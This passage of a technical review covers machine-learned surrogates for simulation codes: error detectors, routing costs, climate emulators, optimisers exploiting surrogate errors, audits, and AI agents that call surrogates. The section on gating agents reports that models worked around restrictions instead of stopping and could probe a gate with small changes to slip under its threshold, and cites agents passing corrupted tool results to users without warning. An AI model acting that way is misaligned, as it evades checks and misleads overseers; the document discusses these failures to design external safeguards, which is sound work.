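The detector can score only the states that the simulation visits, and the surrogate influences which states it visits. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a study of 112 materials in which about 9 per cent of the machine-learned potentials got rare events qualitatively wrong despite very small test errors. For copper iodide, the potential had not learned that a certain defect can form spontaneously. A simulation that uses this potential may never produce the defect, in which case the detector cannot flag it. For another material, the potential predicted a stable arrangement of atoms that does not exist in reality.

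One remedy is to push the simulation towards uncertain states. Kulichenko and colleagues (2023) added a force that drives the atoms towards arrangements on which an ensemble's predictions disagree. In half a nanosecond at 350 kelvin, a proton moved from one part of an acetylacetone molecule to another 90 times with the added force and never in an ordinary simulation. The method helps only if the predictions disagree for the states missing from the training data.

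The configurations that trigger alarms are also unrepresentative by design, so conformal error bars for the finished potential require a separate random sample from the simulation.

### What routing costs

Sending flagged queries to the code limits how much time a surrogate can save. Let one run of the code take one unit of time. The surrogate and its detector take r units for every query, and the detector sends a share p of the queries on to the code. The average time per query is r + p, so

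speed-up = 1 / (r + p).

For a surrogate 1,000 times faster than the code, r = 0.001:

| Flagged share | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 500 |
| 1% | 91 |
| 5% | 19.6 |
| 40% | 2.5 |

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/p, where p is the flagged share. With 5 per cent flagged, making the surrogate ten times faster raises the speed-up only from 19.6 to 20.0, while halving the flagged share raises it to 38.5. The formula leaves out the original training runs and any retraining.

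In a large simulation, one flagged atom can stop all the others. If each of 10,000 atoms independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being flagged at a given step, the simulation will pause at about 9.5 per cent of steps. Cutting out the flagged neighbourhood shortens each calculation but does not reduce the number of pauses.

*Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ryu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of configurations flagged for the quantum code in fixed collections of molecules. The team trained a detector to predict a potential's errors from a molecule's structure, then set its threshold so that the expected error left uncorrected was at most 30 per cent of the average error when the potential handles every configuration. Over eight combinations of dataset and potential, the detector sent 57.8 per cent of configurations to the quantum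 code, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 1.7 if all quantum calculations take equally long. Random selection would have sent 71.6 per cent to meet the same error limit.

A better detector could hardly have improved on this, because even a perfect ranking of the errors would have sent 54.4 per cent. Routing saves much time only when a few queries account for most of the error, and on one of the datasets the errors were spread almost evenly. These potentials also stayed fixed, whereas retraining in a loop like FALCON's can reduce the flagged share.

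Mixing answers from the surrogate and the code can make a result worse. Ryu and colleagues found that on one dataset, routing made it harder to identify each molecule's lowest-energy shape than using the potential alone. The potential's errors for different shapes of one molecule tend to have the same sign, so they cancel when the shapes are compared. Replacing only some of the energies with correct ones removes this cancellation. A simulation that switches between surrogate and code could show an artificial jump in energy for the same reason.

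### Climate emulators and the future

A climate emulator is a surrogate that steps the atmosphere or ocean forward by hours or a month at a time, using its own output as the next input, for decades or centuries of simulated time. Users want it to predict a climate that differs from the one in its training data, so an alarm that only detects this difference is of little use. Emulators trained on observations also have no original simulation code to call instead.

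In *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?*, Schmidt, Benson and colleagues (2026) found that only two of 60 papers citing the atmospheric emulator ACE2 used it in a concrete application. They also point out that the relevant time horizons are far too long to verify directly. Researchers have therefore looked for known climates that can stand in for the future.

*No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a network's errors across seasons indicate its errors under climate change. The study used 200 small network designs that predict monthly rainfall and trained each one twice. One version was trained on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one, and the other was trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs with smaller errors on the seasonal test also tended to have smaller errors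 on 2019–2025. The link was unreliable where climate change had been weak compared with the change of season.

They then applied the seasonal test to seven emulators of small-scale processes such as clouds and convection. Because summer may be harder to predict than winter, they divided a winter-trained model's error on summer data by a summer-trained model's error on the same data. Across 336 trained models and 1,008 tests, this ratio generally rose with the statistical distance between the seasons. A simple physical formula for radiation, with 38 adjustable parameters, was the least affected by the shift but also the least accurate on data like its training data.

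The seasonal test needs no new simulations and can help users choose between emulators, but it does not show how large the errors will be in a much warmer climate. These tests also scored individual predictions rather than long runs, so they do not measure feedback drift.

In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) trained an ocean emulator on a simulation of the pre-industrial climate. They then ran it for 100 years with surface conditions from the mid-Holocene, 6,000 years ago, when Earth's orbit was different and changed the timing and strength of the seasons. A full climate model had already simulated that period, so they had a reference for checking the emulator.

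The emulator's pattern of change in the upper Pacific's seasonal temperature range had a correlation of 0.87 with the climate model's. A network that received only the surface conditions, without the state of the ocean, reached 0.27, so the emulator had learned something about how the ocean behaves. But its response was too weak, varying from place to place by only 0.66 times the correct amount, and it missed slow changes in the deep ocean. Longer training improved the usual error measures but did not reliably improve this response.

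Subel and Zanna call the mid-Holocene out-of-sample but in-distribution, because it combines familiar values in new patterns. At most 0.01 per cent of temperature and salinity values in any region fell outside the training range, so a range check on single values would have passed almost all of them despite the weak response. Even around the time that carbon dioxide doubled in a simulation, the share was at most 0.7 per cent.

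## What happens when a search chooses the inputs

An optimiser searches for the input with the highest predicted score. A prediction can be high because the design is good or because the surrogate overestimates its performance, so the search tends to favour inputs where the surrogate errs in this direction. A running simulation can also drift into states where its surrogate is wrong, but it doesn't select states by their predicted scores.

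Suppose ten designs all have a true score of 100, and the surrogate predicts 98 for five of them and 102 for the other five. Its errors average zero, but the search picks a design with a prediction of 102, so the winner's predicted score is always 2 too high. This selection effect may explain part of the larger error among Verrinder and Markham's 37 winning laser designs, in addition to the sparse training data they suspected.

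Optimising through a neural network also resembles an adversarial attack, in which a small change to an input greatly changes the network's output. Bouchet and Vidal (2025), in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*, changed each pixel in a photograph of a dog by at most 1 per cent of its range, and a standard image classifier then labelled the dog a crane with almost 100 per cent confidence. They use the same attack algorithms to find better inputs for surrogates. An optimiser that can adjust so many inputs can find changes that raise the prediction without improving the design.

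### How much the surrogate overstates the winner

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, put limits on this effect. Suppose a search picks the highest prediction among N candidates, and the surrogate's errors average zero, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The surrogate then overstates the winner by an average of at most

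2σ√(ln N).

They also give a case in which the average is at least (1 − 1/e)σz, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. In this case all the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, so one can also calculate the average directly. The table gives all three values in units of σ.

| Candidates | Lower bound for this case | Actual average for this case | Upper bound for any case |
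|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 7.4 |

A sharper version of the upper bound, σ√(2 ln(N + 1)), gives 3.7 for 1,000 candidates.

Real differences between candidates reduce the effect, because a high prediction is then more likely to reflect a good design. If the true scores also follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 3σ, the surrogate overstates the score of the winner among 1,000 candidates by only about 1.0σ on average. But the formula assumes that errors average zero. Outside the domain of trust, a surrogate may overstate the scores of a whole region of designs, so the winner's error can be much larger than the table shows.

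### Why a high R² is not enough

Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have an R² arbitrarily close to 1 and still lead the search to the worst candidate. For example, if half of 1,000 candidates have a true score of 1 and half have a true score of 0, a surrogate might predict 1.1 for one of the candidates that scores 0 and be exact for all the others. Its R² is 0.995, but the search picks the candidate it got wrong. A surrogate with a very low R² can also lead the search to the best candidate. If two candidates have true scores of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 3, its R² is −7, but the search picks the better one.

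The search picks the candidate that the surrogate ranks best, so its result depends on the order of the predictions. Ma and Zhao show that this candidate's true score is within ε of the best true score in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two candidates whose true scores differ by more than ε.

When the ranking is wrong, searching harder can make the result worse. In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) had language models design genetic circuits, networks of genes that compute logic functions in a cell. A simple simulator scored the designs during the search, and Flynn checked the final ones against more detailed reference calculations. In one test, the reference measured how much the circuit slows the cell's growth, which the simulator does not represent. As the search continued, the loss rose from 0.56 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the best design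 and 1 the worst. Under a second reference, which agreed with the simulator about the best design, the same search reduced the loss from 0.31 to 0.20.

### Rare errors in a large pool

Let p be the share of candidates that the surrogate overstates by more than the user can tolerate. In a random pool of N candidates, the chance of at least one such candidate is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If the probability p that a candidate is bad is one in 1,000, a pool of 1,000 candidates has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one bad candidate. The search picks a bad candidate only if its prediction is the highest in the pool, so this probability is an upper limit on how often the winner is bad.

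Even a good detector does not remove the problem. Suppose the surrogate badly overrates 1 per cent of candidates and the detector catches 90 per cent of those. One candidate in 1,000 is then badly overrated but not flagged, so a pool of 1,000 still has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such candidate.

Whether a search selects candidates that the surrogate overstates depends on where the errors lie. Ma and Zhao used the same recipe to fit two linear surrogates. These overstated 24.7 and 25.2 per cent of random candidates by more than the tolerance, so a test on random candidates could not have distinguished them. In simulated searches over pools of 1,000 candidates, however, the winner was always such a candidate with one surrogate and never with the other.

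### Auditing the winners

Ma and Zhao therefore recommend testing the winners. In each round of their audit, the user draws a new pool of inputs, uses the surrogate to pick a winner, and runs the code on that winner alone. If 300 rounds produce no bad winner, the user can be 95 per cent confident that the search picks a bad one at most 1 per cent of the time.

Getting the same assurance from random candidates takes far more runs of the code. For pools of 1,000, the user would have to show that p is at most one in 100,000, which requires about 300,000 runs without a bad prediction.

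The guarantee applies to a search that picks one winner from a randomly drawn pool. For an optimiser that uses each result to choose its next query, a fair audit would have to repeat the whole optimisation in every round.

Another rule is that only runs of the simulation code may certify a result. Predictions can suggest candidates and even serve as extra training data, but they must not count as measurements. Suppose two designs have true scores of 0 and 1, but the surrogate predicts 1 and 0. If a program repeatedly records these predictions as measurements, its error bars shrink until it certifies the worse design without having run the code once. If certification uses only the code's results, a bad surrogate can waste runs but cannot make a false certificate more likely.

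### Tests on 432 surrogates

Ma and Zhao tested the audit on three tasks where they had every candidate's true score: 1,152 settings of a gradient-boosting model, 576 settings of a support vector machine, and 15,625 designs for an image-recognition network. Each true score comes from training a model rather than running a simulation code, but the problem is the same because each evaluation takes a lot of computation.

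They fitted 432 surrogates of six types, half on random candidates and half only on candidates with below-median scores. For each surrogate, they measured how often a single random candidate beats the one the surrogate ranks first in a separate pool by more than a set margin. The table gives the strength of the rank correlations of this statistic and of R² with average regret, which is how far the top-ranked candidate's true score falls short of the best in its pool of 100.

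| Task | Training candidates | Audit, many rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | random | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting | below median | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Support vector machine | random | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Support vector machine | below median | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Image network | random | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Image network | below median | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

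As Ma and Zhao acknowledge, a high correlation should be expected because the audit imitates the search. The weak results for R² are more informative, because most users look at R² and cannot tell from its value which kind of task they have.

Conformal error bars fail here for a related reason, which is that a winner is not exchangeable with randomly chosen calibration cases. Ma and Zhao used 120 true evaluations to set a conformal lower limit that should fail 20 per cent of the time. It failed 12 to 23 per cent of the time on random candidates, but up to 99 per cent on the winners of pools of 100. A limit set from 120 audited winners failed at most 15 per cent of the time.

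### What an audit costs and when it expires

The user sets this second kind of limit by running the code on the winners of 120 pools and taking the 12th-lowest true score. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 20 per cent of future winners will score lower. The limit does not show whether the pool contained something better. Showing that the winner is close to the best in its pool takes far more evaluations, at least 5,990 for pools of 100 and a failure rate of 10 per cent. Ma and Zhao prove that no other kind of audit can greatly reduce this number.

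On the image-network task, the surrogate found designs in the top 1 per cent with 25 times fewer true evaluations than random sampling. Including the 200 evaluations used for training and the 120 used for the smaller audit, it needed 14 times fewer over 100 designs and broke even after about four. A search method that learns from its own results would be a stronger baseline than random sampling.

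An audit applies to one trained surrogate and one source of candidates, so it is no longer valid when either changes. Ma and Zhao added increasing numbers of weak designs to the pools after the audit. The share of winners below the limit first exceeded 20 per cent when about a fifth of the sampling probability had shifted to the weak designs, and reached 27 per cent at about two-fifths. Repeating the audit restored a valid limit in all 48 tests. A loop that retrains its surrogate after every few runs of the code would need a new audit each time, which could use up the computing time the surrogate saves.

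### Laser pulses and on-chip inductors

*Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* describes a network that generates laser pulses to produce a desired fusion result. During training, a fixed surrogate of the fusion code LILAC predicts the result of each pulse, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to bring the prediction closer to the target. The paper identifies the risk that the network will exploit the surrogate's errors. A pulse that hits the target according to the surrogate can miss it in LILAC by as much as the surrogate's error for that pulse, so the miss can be large where the surrogate is inaccurate.

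The researchers also tried optimising 12 pulse parameters directly against a surrogate. This often produced pulses that were unlike the training data and for which the surrogate's predictions were unreliable.

To test the generator, they took 60 pulses that already performed well and asked for 10 per cent more fusion yield without more laser energy. For each pulse they generated 20 candidates, kept those for which the surrogate predicted a gain of at least 10 per cent, and ran the best of them in LILAC. The average gain was 17.7 per cent. Of the pulses run in LILAC, 86 per cent exceeded the 10 per cent target, and the rest fell short despite the surrogate's prediction. A second type of generator achieved an average gain of only 2.8 per cent. If its pulses also needed a predicted gain of at least 10 per cent, the surrogate overstated their gains by at least 7 percentage points on average.

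*HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for on-chip inductors, the tiny metal coils in radio chips, and calls it the "optimization illusion". The surrogate is accurate on held-out designs and the optimiser reports that its design meets the target, but an electromagnetic simulation shows that it doesn't. This happens mostly near the limits of achievable performance, where training examples are scarce.

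In an illustration by Song and colleagues, the predicted and simulated curves of the coil's quality factor, a measure of how little energy it loses, have similar shapes, but the simulated peak is shifted enough to miss the target. An engineer looking only at the predicted curve would see nothing wrong. Song and colleagues do not report how often this happens. They choose half of their training designs to fill gaps in the range of performance, and they simulate the final layout. If the layout fails, they restart or adjust the search.

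### Penalties, conservative scores and trust regions

One defence is to subtract a penalty for distance from the training data, so that the search maximises

s(x) − λd(x),

where d(x) is the distance and λ sets the size of the penalty. Three invented designs illustrate the drawback.

| Design | Distance | Prediction | Score with λ = 2 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 14 | 6 | 13 |
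| C | 4 | 15 | 7 | 6 |

Without a penalty, the search picks C, which is the worst. With the penalty, it picks A, which is safe, but it misses B. No value of λ makes the search pick B, because C is equally far away and has a higher prediction. The user has to run the simulation code on both B and C to find out which is the discovery.

The laser-pulse generator shows a similar trade-off. Part of its training rewards pulses that resemble those in the training data. Raising the weight on this part from 0.2 to 1.0, while lowering the weight on the surrogate's predictions from 0.8 to zero, reduced the average difference between pulses generated for the same target from 0.66 to 0.13. With no weight on resemblance, the generator did not learn to produce physically realistic pulses.

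Distance from the training data also predicts which surrogates will mislead a search better for some model types than for others. Ma and Zhao measured how far each surrogate's ten top-ranked candidates lay from the training data. This distance had an AUROC of 0.97 for identifying the linear surrogates that led to bad winners. For gradient-boosted trees the AUROC was 0.35, though only seven of those 60 surrogates led to bad winners.

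A conservative model lowers its predictions where it is uncertain, or predicts low values everywhere. With an ensemble, for example, the search can maximise the mean prediction minus a multiple of the spread. This works only if the spread is large where the surrogate's predictions are too high. For the stretched carbon crystals, the spread levelled off or fell as the error grew, so the penalty would have been too small where the error was largest. Another approach trains the surrogate to predict a low percentile of the likely scores. Ma and Zhao used the 20th percentile and found that one surrogate was safe, while another with the same settings gave disappointing results in 30 per cent of searches.

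Flynn measured the effect of caution in the genetic-circuit task. The low-compute score came from a simple simulator and partly measured a different property from the reference, so the figures are only a rough guide to learned surrogates. Cautious versions of the score did worse than the plain score in three of four comparisons. In a separate count of 608 selections, caution improved 61, worsened 137 and left 410 unchanged. Disagreement among the versions of the simulator was almost unrelated to the quality lost (median rank correlation 0.09).

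A trust region limits each step of the search to the neighbourhood of the best design already checked with the code. The optimiser finds the best predicted design there, runs the code on it, and compares the actual improvement with the predicted one. If the surrogate predicted a gain of 10, the region grows when the actual gain is 9 and shrinks when it is 1. As with the ellipsoids in adaptive tabulation, the region grows only after the software has measured the approximation's error. Each step requires a run of the code, and the search can miss a better design that lies beyond a stretch of worse ones.

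Song and colleagues use a softer version, a penalty for moving away from the starting layout, when they fit an inductive device into a complete circuit. The simulator evaluates every design at that stage, so the penalty mainly keeps the search short and the layout realistic.

In Flynn's tests, re-scoring the best designs with the reference calculation worked better than caution. Using 34 per cent of the budget for this reduced the average loss from 0.305 to 0.016. Using the whole budget for the reference calculation gave an average loss of 0.034, because it left too few evaluations for searching. Flynn chose the 34 per cent using the same cases, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

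Those checks can also repair the surrogate. On an artificial problem, Ma and Zhao took a perfect surrogate and inflated some of its predictions until it failed the audit. Correcting predictions in order from the highest down restored the surrogate after 50 to 530 true evaluations, while correcting them at random did not restore it within 6,400 evaluations in any test.

### Searching for failures on purpose

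Because a search tends to find a surrogate's errors, it can also be used to test the surrogate before anyone relies on it. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to look for failures in machine-learned interatomic potentials. An agent studies benchmark results, proposes a way the potential might fail, and writes down the expected failure before testing it. Other agents then run simulations with the potential and with several separately trained ones, looking for disagreement and for violations of physics. The agents can reject a suspected failure or pass it to a human expert, but they cannot confirm it. Confirmation may require quantum-mechanical calculations, which the agents do not run.

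In one search, the agents tested MACE-MPA-0 on 112 combinations of a metal surface and an atom or molecule attached to it. They suspected errors in the 40 that combined certain metals with oxygen or fluorine. In 27 of those 40, and in none of the other 72, the potential gave the attached state a higher energy than the separated parts. The agents traced this to training data that mixed two incompatible kinds of quantum-mechanical calculation. Because the fault is in the training outputs, a detector that uses only inputs could not find it.

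Other researchers had already reported this problem, and the language model's training data may have included it, though Okuno and colleagues found no sign of it in the material they gave the agents. The search also did not choose inputs at random, so 27 in 40 is not an estimate of how often the potential fails in ordinary use.

An earlier version of the system found a failure that a benchmark could not detect. The potential MACE-MPA-0 matched the measured binding energy of carbon monoxide on copper to within 0.04 electronvolts. The benchmark tests only the molecule's resting position, so an agent lifted the molecule off the surface step by step and found an energy barrier. In a later check, the potential predicted a barrier of 0.208 electronvolts, while quantum-mechanical calculations on the same path gave 0.022. In a simulation using this potential, the molecule would leave or attach to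 the surface too rarely.

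## Flagging an AI agent that relies on a surrogate

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and calls tools to carry it out. If one of those tools is a surrogate, the agent chooses its inputs and decides how to use its outputs. Like an optimiser, an agent that looks for the best result tends to favour inputs for which the surrogate predicts a better result than the simulation would give.

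An engineer setting up an optimisation chooses the variables and their limits in advance, but an agent can choose new ones partway through, so the most important query may go unreviewed. The agent also uses the surrogate's answers in later steps, for example using a predicted temperature to size a pump and then price it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) warns that one early decision made with low confidence can leave an agent highly confident in a wrong final result. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long task has to summarise its earlier work, and the summary can easily lose a warning attached to one number out of hundreds.

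### Agents that already call surrogates

*Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing* (Menon, Jekel and colleagues, March 2026) describes MADA, a group of agents that explore designs on a supercomputer. In one study, the agents used a surrogate for a simulation of a copper plate hitting a copper target at 2 kilometres per second. The shock turns small bumps on the target's surface into jets, and the agents searched for the surface shapes that give the smallest and largest jets.

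Four numbers describe the shape, each between −0.25 and 0.25 centimetres. The surrogate was trained on 1,024 simulations spread over this range, and its average error on held-out shapes is below 5 per cent. It runs in about 10 milliseconds, while the simulation takes about 30 minutes. The agents call it through a tool server, a program that offers functions to language models in a standard format. The simulation codes have similar servers, so a user can replace the surrogate with the full simulation without changing the agent that chooses the designs.

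MADA's agent gets its limits mainly from the user's written description of the problem. The tool servers run general input checks and return an error message when a value is wrong, but Menon and colleagues do not describe a check against the surrogate's training range or a domain score returned with the surrogate's output.

This probably did little harm here, because 1,024 points in four dimensions are about as dense as a grid with five or six points along each side, so these runs cover their range far better than the laser designs cover theirs. The search still went to corners of the range, at the edge of the data. In the shapes that the agent recommended for the largest jet, the four numbers alternate between the upper and lower limit. Menon and colleagues recommend checking the best candidates with the full simulation, and report that simulations confirmed the region that the surrogate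 had identified.

The materials agent in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, November 2026) has no enforced limit either. It consists of Claude Code, a commercial coding assistant, connected to a large database of quantum-mechanical calculations and to several surrogates trained on that database. Each surrogate's description gives its average error on test materials, such as 0.17 electronvolts for the band gap, which determines what light a semiconductor can absorb. The agent uses these errors to decide how far to trust a prediction.

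An average error doesn't measure the error for the particular material in a query. The agent partly made up for this by testing the interatomic potential on known compounds before relying on it for new structures. It found agreement to within about 10 millielectronvolts per atom. It also stated in its answer that the new results had not been checked with quantum-mechanical calculations.

The agent's choice of material was less successful. The user wanted a solar absorber with a band gap of about 1.3 to 1.6 electronvolts. The surrogate predicted 1.21 for a newly generated structure, while the figure for the agent's existing candidate was 0.68. The agent kept the existing candidate and listed the new structure as a backup in case a more accurate calculation gave too small a gap. Pires and colleagues later ran that calculation and found 1.63 for the backup and 0.98 for the agent's choice, so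 the backup was closer to the requested range. Each example comes from a single run, so it shows what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

*State Machine Structured Agents for Physical Science Reasoning* (Millison, Sleeman and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for questions about ocean circulation, in which a language model has access to a simplified ocean model and several deep-learning models. The software keeps the state of the analysis in a structured record, and the interface to each tool enforces physical feasibility. But a physically feasible query can still fall outside the domain where a surrogate can be trusted. For example, a collapsed circulation is physically possible, so a query about one can pass such a check even if the training data contain nothing similar.

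*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Sara, an agent that uses a surrogate to choose which experiment to run next. Sara can see the surrogate's uncertainty, override its suggestions and move the bounds of the search. This freedom is fairly safe because a real evaluation follows every choice, so a bad choice wastes an experiment but does not produce a false result. If the surrogate's predictions counted as results, the agent could use the same freedom to remove its own safeguard.

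### Whether agents heed a warning

No published experiment seems to measure whether agents heed a warning from a surrogate of a simulation code. In the closest test, *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave language models a trained network that sorts scientific papers into 40 subjects. One call returned the predicted subject and the network's confidence in it. Another returned an anomaly score meant to flag papers that the network had probably misclassified.

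The agent could make up to six calls per paper, but in 83 per cent of cases the largest model tested made only one and never looked at the anomaly score. Its answers matched the tool's at least 97.6 per cent of the time, even on a group of papers where the tool was right only 30 per cent of the time. The instructions encouraged the agent to use the tool, and the largest model had only 7 billion parameters. But agreement with the tool rose from 60 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 98 per cent at 7 billion, so a larger model would not necessarily disagree with it more often.

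*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by corrupting the results of their tools. In one test the tool ran code to solve arithmetic problems, and the researchers multiplied or divided each number it returned by a factor of up to two, sometimes also reversing its sign. The agents gave the corrupted number as their answer in 35.5 per cent of cases on average, and in 33.5 per cent of cases on problems they could solve without the tool. An agent using a surrogate will usually have no answer of its own to compare with the surrogate's.

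Some agents questioned a corrupted result in their reasoning, or wrote down the right value, and then gave the user the wrong one without a warning. Labeling web search results as low-reliability made every model tested less likely to repeat false content, but only partly solved the problem. Instructions to verify results helped with all three tools in the study.

Information alone also had a limited effect in an experiment with a process simulator. Zhu, Tong and Ren (2026), in *Post-Edit Re-Verification in Simulator-Backed Engineering Agents*, asked five models to correct the outlet pressure of a simulated gas-processing line. After each change, the agent could see that the design had changed since the last simulation, but it ran a new simulation before changing the design again in only 32 of 120 runs. The number rose to 94 when two extra sentences in the instructions told it to do this,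 although one model still did so in only 1 of its 24 runs. The software allowed further changes without a new simulation. Blocking them until the simulation had run would have enforced the rule whether or not the model followed the instruction.

Agents can make good use of a score that arrives with the result. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) used a cheaper language model to estimate how trustworthy each of an agent's tool calls was. Adding this score to the tool's result raised task completion rates by 12 and 14 percentage points on two benchmarks. Where errors were silent, the real scores also worked better than random numbers, so the gain did not come only from prompting the agent to think again.

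### A gate outside the agent

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026) concludes that no standard protocol exists for deciding when an agent may accept a surrogate's output and when it must run the original code. The experiments above suggest a design that relies as little as possible on the agent's own caution, although nobody seems to have tested such a design as a whole.

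The surrogate's tool returns a record containing the predicted value, an error bar, a domain score, the reason for any alarm and the model version. It returns these together because an agent may never make a second call for the warning. If the domain score crosses its threshold, the tool omits the error bar because the error bar's calibration no longer applies. The model version lets a user find every result from a surrogate that later proves faulty. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) recommends structured diagnostics of this kind for simulators, so that checks depend less on how well a language model interprets prose.

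A gate then handles the record before the agent receives it. The gate is ordinary software, and the agent cannot change its thresholds, reference data or log. It has three options:

- **Accept:** the domain score is below the threshold, so the agent receives the record.
- **Route:** the score is above the threshold, or the error bar crosses a limit that matters for the decision, so the gate runs the simulation code. If the run is slow, the agent can continue with the surrogate's value, which carries a flag until the code finishes.
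- **Refuse:** the input is physically impossible or the code cannot run it, so the agent receives the reason but no value.

*MLE-World* (2026) uses a similar gate in a system where agents write machine-learning programs. A learned model predicts each program's output, and the model's confidence determines whether the program must actually be run. On held-out programs, higher-confidence predictions were more often right.

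The gate has to be outside the agent because an agent working to finish a task may try to get around a limit. In most of the cases Anthropic described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), its model Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Even if the agent cannot change the gate, it can keep making small changes to a refused query until the score falls just below the threshold. The log should therefore include refused queries, and the user should check a few of the accepted queries that came soon after a refusal.

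### Carrying the flag into later results

Every result needs a list of the flagged values it depends on. A program should merge these lists automatically whenever results are added, averaged or compared, because a language model can overlook even useful information. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes tests in which agents came across the solution to their programming task. On one benchmark, in more than 96 per cent of the cases where an agent saw the solution but did not use it, the agent did not mention the solution in its reasoning.

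A choice between designs also depends on the predictions for the rejected designs. Suppose an agent picks the best of 60 designs, and the predictions for seven of the others are flagged. The prediction for the chosen design may be sound, but one of the seven may have been rejected only because the surrogate underestimated its performance. All seven flags therefore apply to the claim that the chosen design is the best.

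The drawback is that flags accumulate. Even if only 1 per cent of predictions are flagged, independently of one another, most results that use 100 predictions will depend on at least one flagged value. To keep the flags useful, the software can vary each flagged value across a plausible range and check whether the conclusion changes. It can then run the simulation code first for the values that change the conclusion.

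A flag is most likely to get lost in a written summary. In MADA, agents share summarised results with one another, and Menon and colleagues note that each handoff can cause miscommunication. One solution is for the agent to insert a reference to a record instead of typing a number. The software then prints the number with its flag, and marks any number that has no record.

The reviewer also needs to see more than the finished text. Ding and colleagues describe a study of a coding agent in which people could give feedback only on the visible output. The agent never completed a full task, because different faults in the code can produce the same output. Progress resumed when the feedback could draw on the code. The equivalent for a surrogate is a list of the agent's conclusions that shows how many surrogate predictions each conclusion uses and which of those predictions are flagged.

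### One query from start to finish

An invented example shows how the parts fit together. An agent has to find the smallest pump that keeps a power converter below 50 °C. The converter gives off 1,000 watts into a metal plate, which water cools through internal channels. The water enters at 20 °C. A surrogate predicts the plate's highest temperature from its shape and the flow of water. The surrogate's training runs cover flows from 1 to 6 litres per minute, and each run of the code takes 40 minutes. The agent has a design that works at 2 litres per minute and asks what would happen at 0.41. The tool returns this record:

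| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | 47 °C |
| Error bar | none (±2 °C applies only to familiar inputs) |
| Domain score | 2.3, where 1 is the alarm threshold |
| Reason | flow is 0.41 litres per minute; the training minimum is 1 |
| Model version | 3 |

If the tool had returned only the value, the agent would have chosen the small pump because 47 is below 50. It might then have calculated the savings in weight and electricity, and reported that the system needs 80 per cent less water flow. The report would not include the temperature, so a reader would have no reason to question it.

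Because the score is above 1, the gate starts a run of the code. The agent continues with 47 °C as a provisional value, and the pump size, weight and electricity savings all inherit its flag. A person who reviews the project at this point sees the following list:

| Conclusion | Predictions used | Still flagged | Replaced by code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider channels lower the temperature | 40 | 0 | 2 |
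| Design 17 is the best of 60 | 60 | 7 | 3 |
| A flow of 0.41 litres per minute is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The list shows that the case for the small pump relies entirely on one doubtful prediction. After 40 minutes the code returns 66 °C. The software replaces the provisional value with this result, recalculates everything that depends on it and reports that the small pump fails.

A physics check in the gate could have rejected the prediction without running the code. Water flowing at 0.41 litres per minute warms by about 35 °C when it carries away 1,000 watts, so it leaves the plate at 55 °C. Because the plate heats the water, it must be at least that hot at the outlet, so the predicted maximum plate temperature of 47 °C is impossible.

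### Many small steps

The agent could also reach the same query gradually. Starting at 2 litres per minute, it might cut the flow by 10 per cent, see that the predicted temperature is still acceptable, and repeat. After 15 steps the flow would be 0.41 litres per minute. A gate that compares each query with the last accepted one would pass all 15 because each step is small, but one that compares each query with the training runs would raise an alarm at the seventh step, when the flow falls to 0.96.

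Only runs of the simulation code should therefore add to the reference data. If accepted surrogate predictions were added too, each step would extend the apparent domain slightly, and the agent could move any distance from the simulated points without triggering an alarm. Running the code at 0.96 litres per minute may well show that the surrogate is still accurate there. That would justify extending the domain a short way around that point, as in adaptive tabulation, but not as far as 0.41 litres per minute.

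As in a running simulation, errors can build up even while every query stays inside the domain. If ten predictions in a chain are each 2 per cent too high and their errors multiply, the result is 22 per cent too high, although each prediction was within a tolerance of 5 per cent. The record for a derived result should include the combined error of the whole chain. If the combined error exceeds the tolerance, the gate can run the code on an intermediate step to measure the accumulated error.

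### Errors in the agent's own reasoning

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from correct numbers. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) gave agents a particle-physics simulation and asked whether the arrival times of light at a detector can distinguish muons from electrons. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and in 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini models, the agent reached a result that held at the settings it presented as evidence, but defended it with a general claim or a physical explanation that its own data contradicted.

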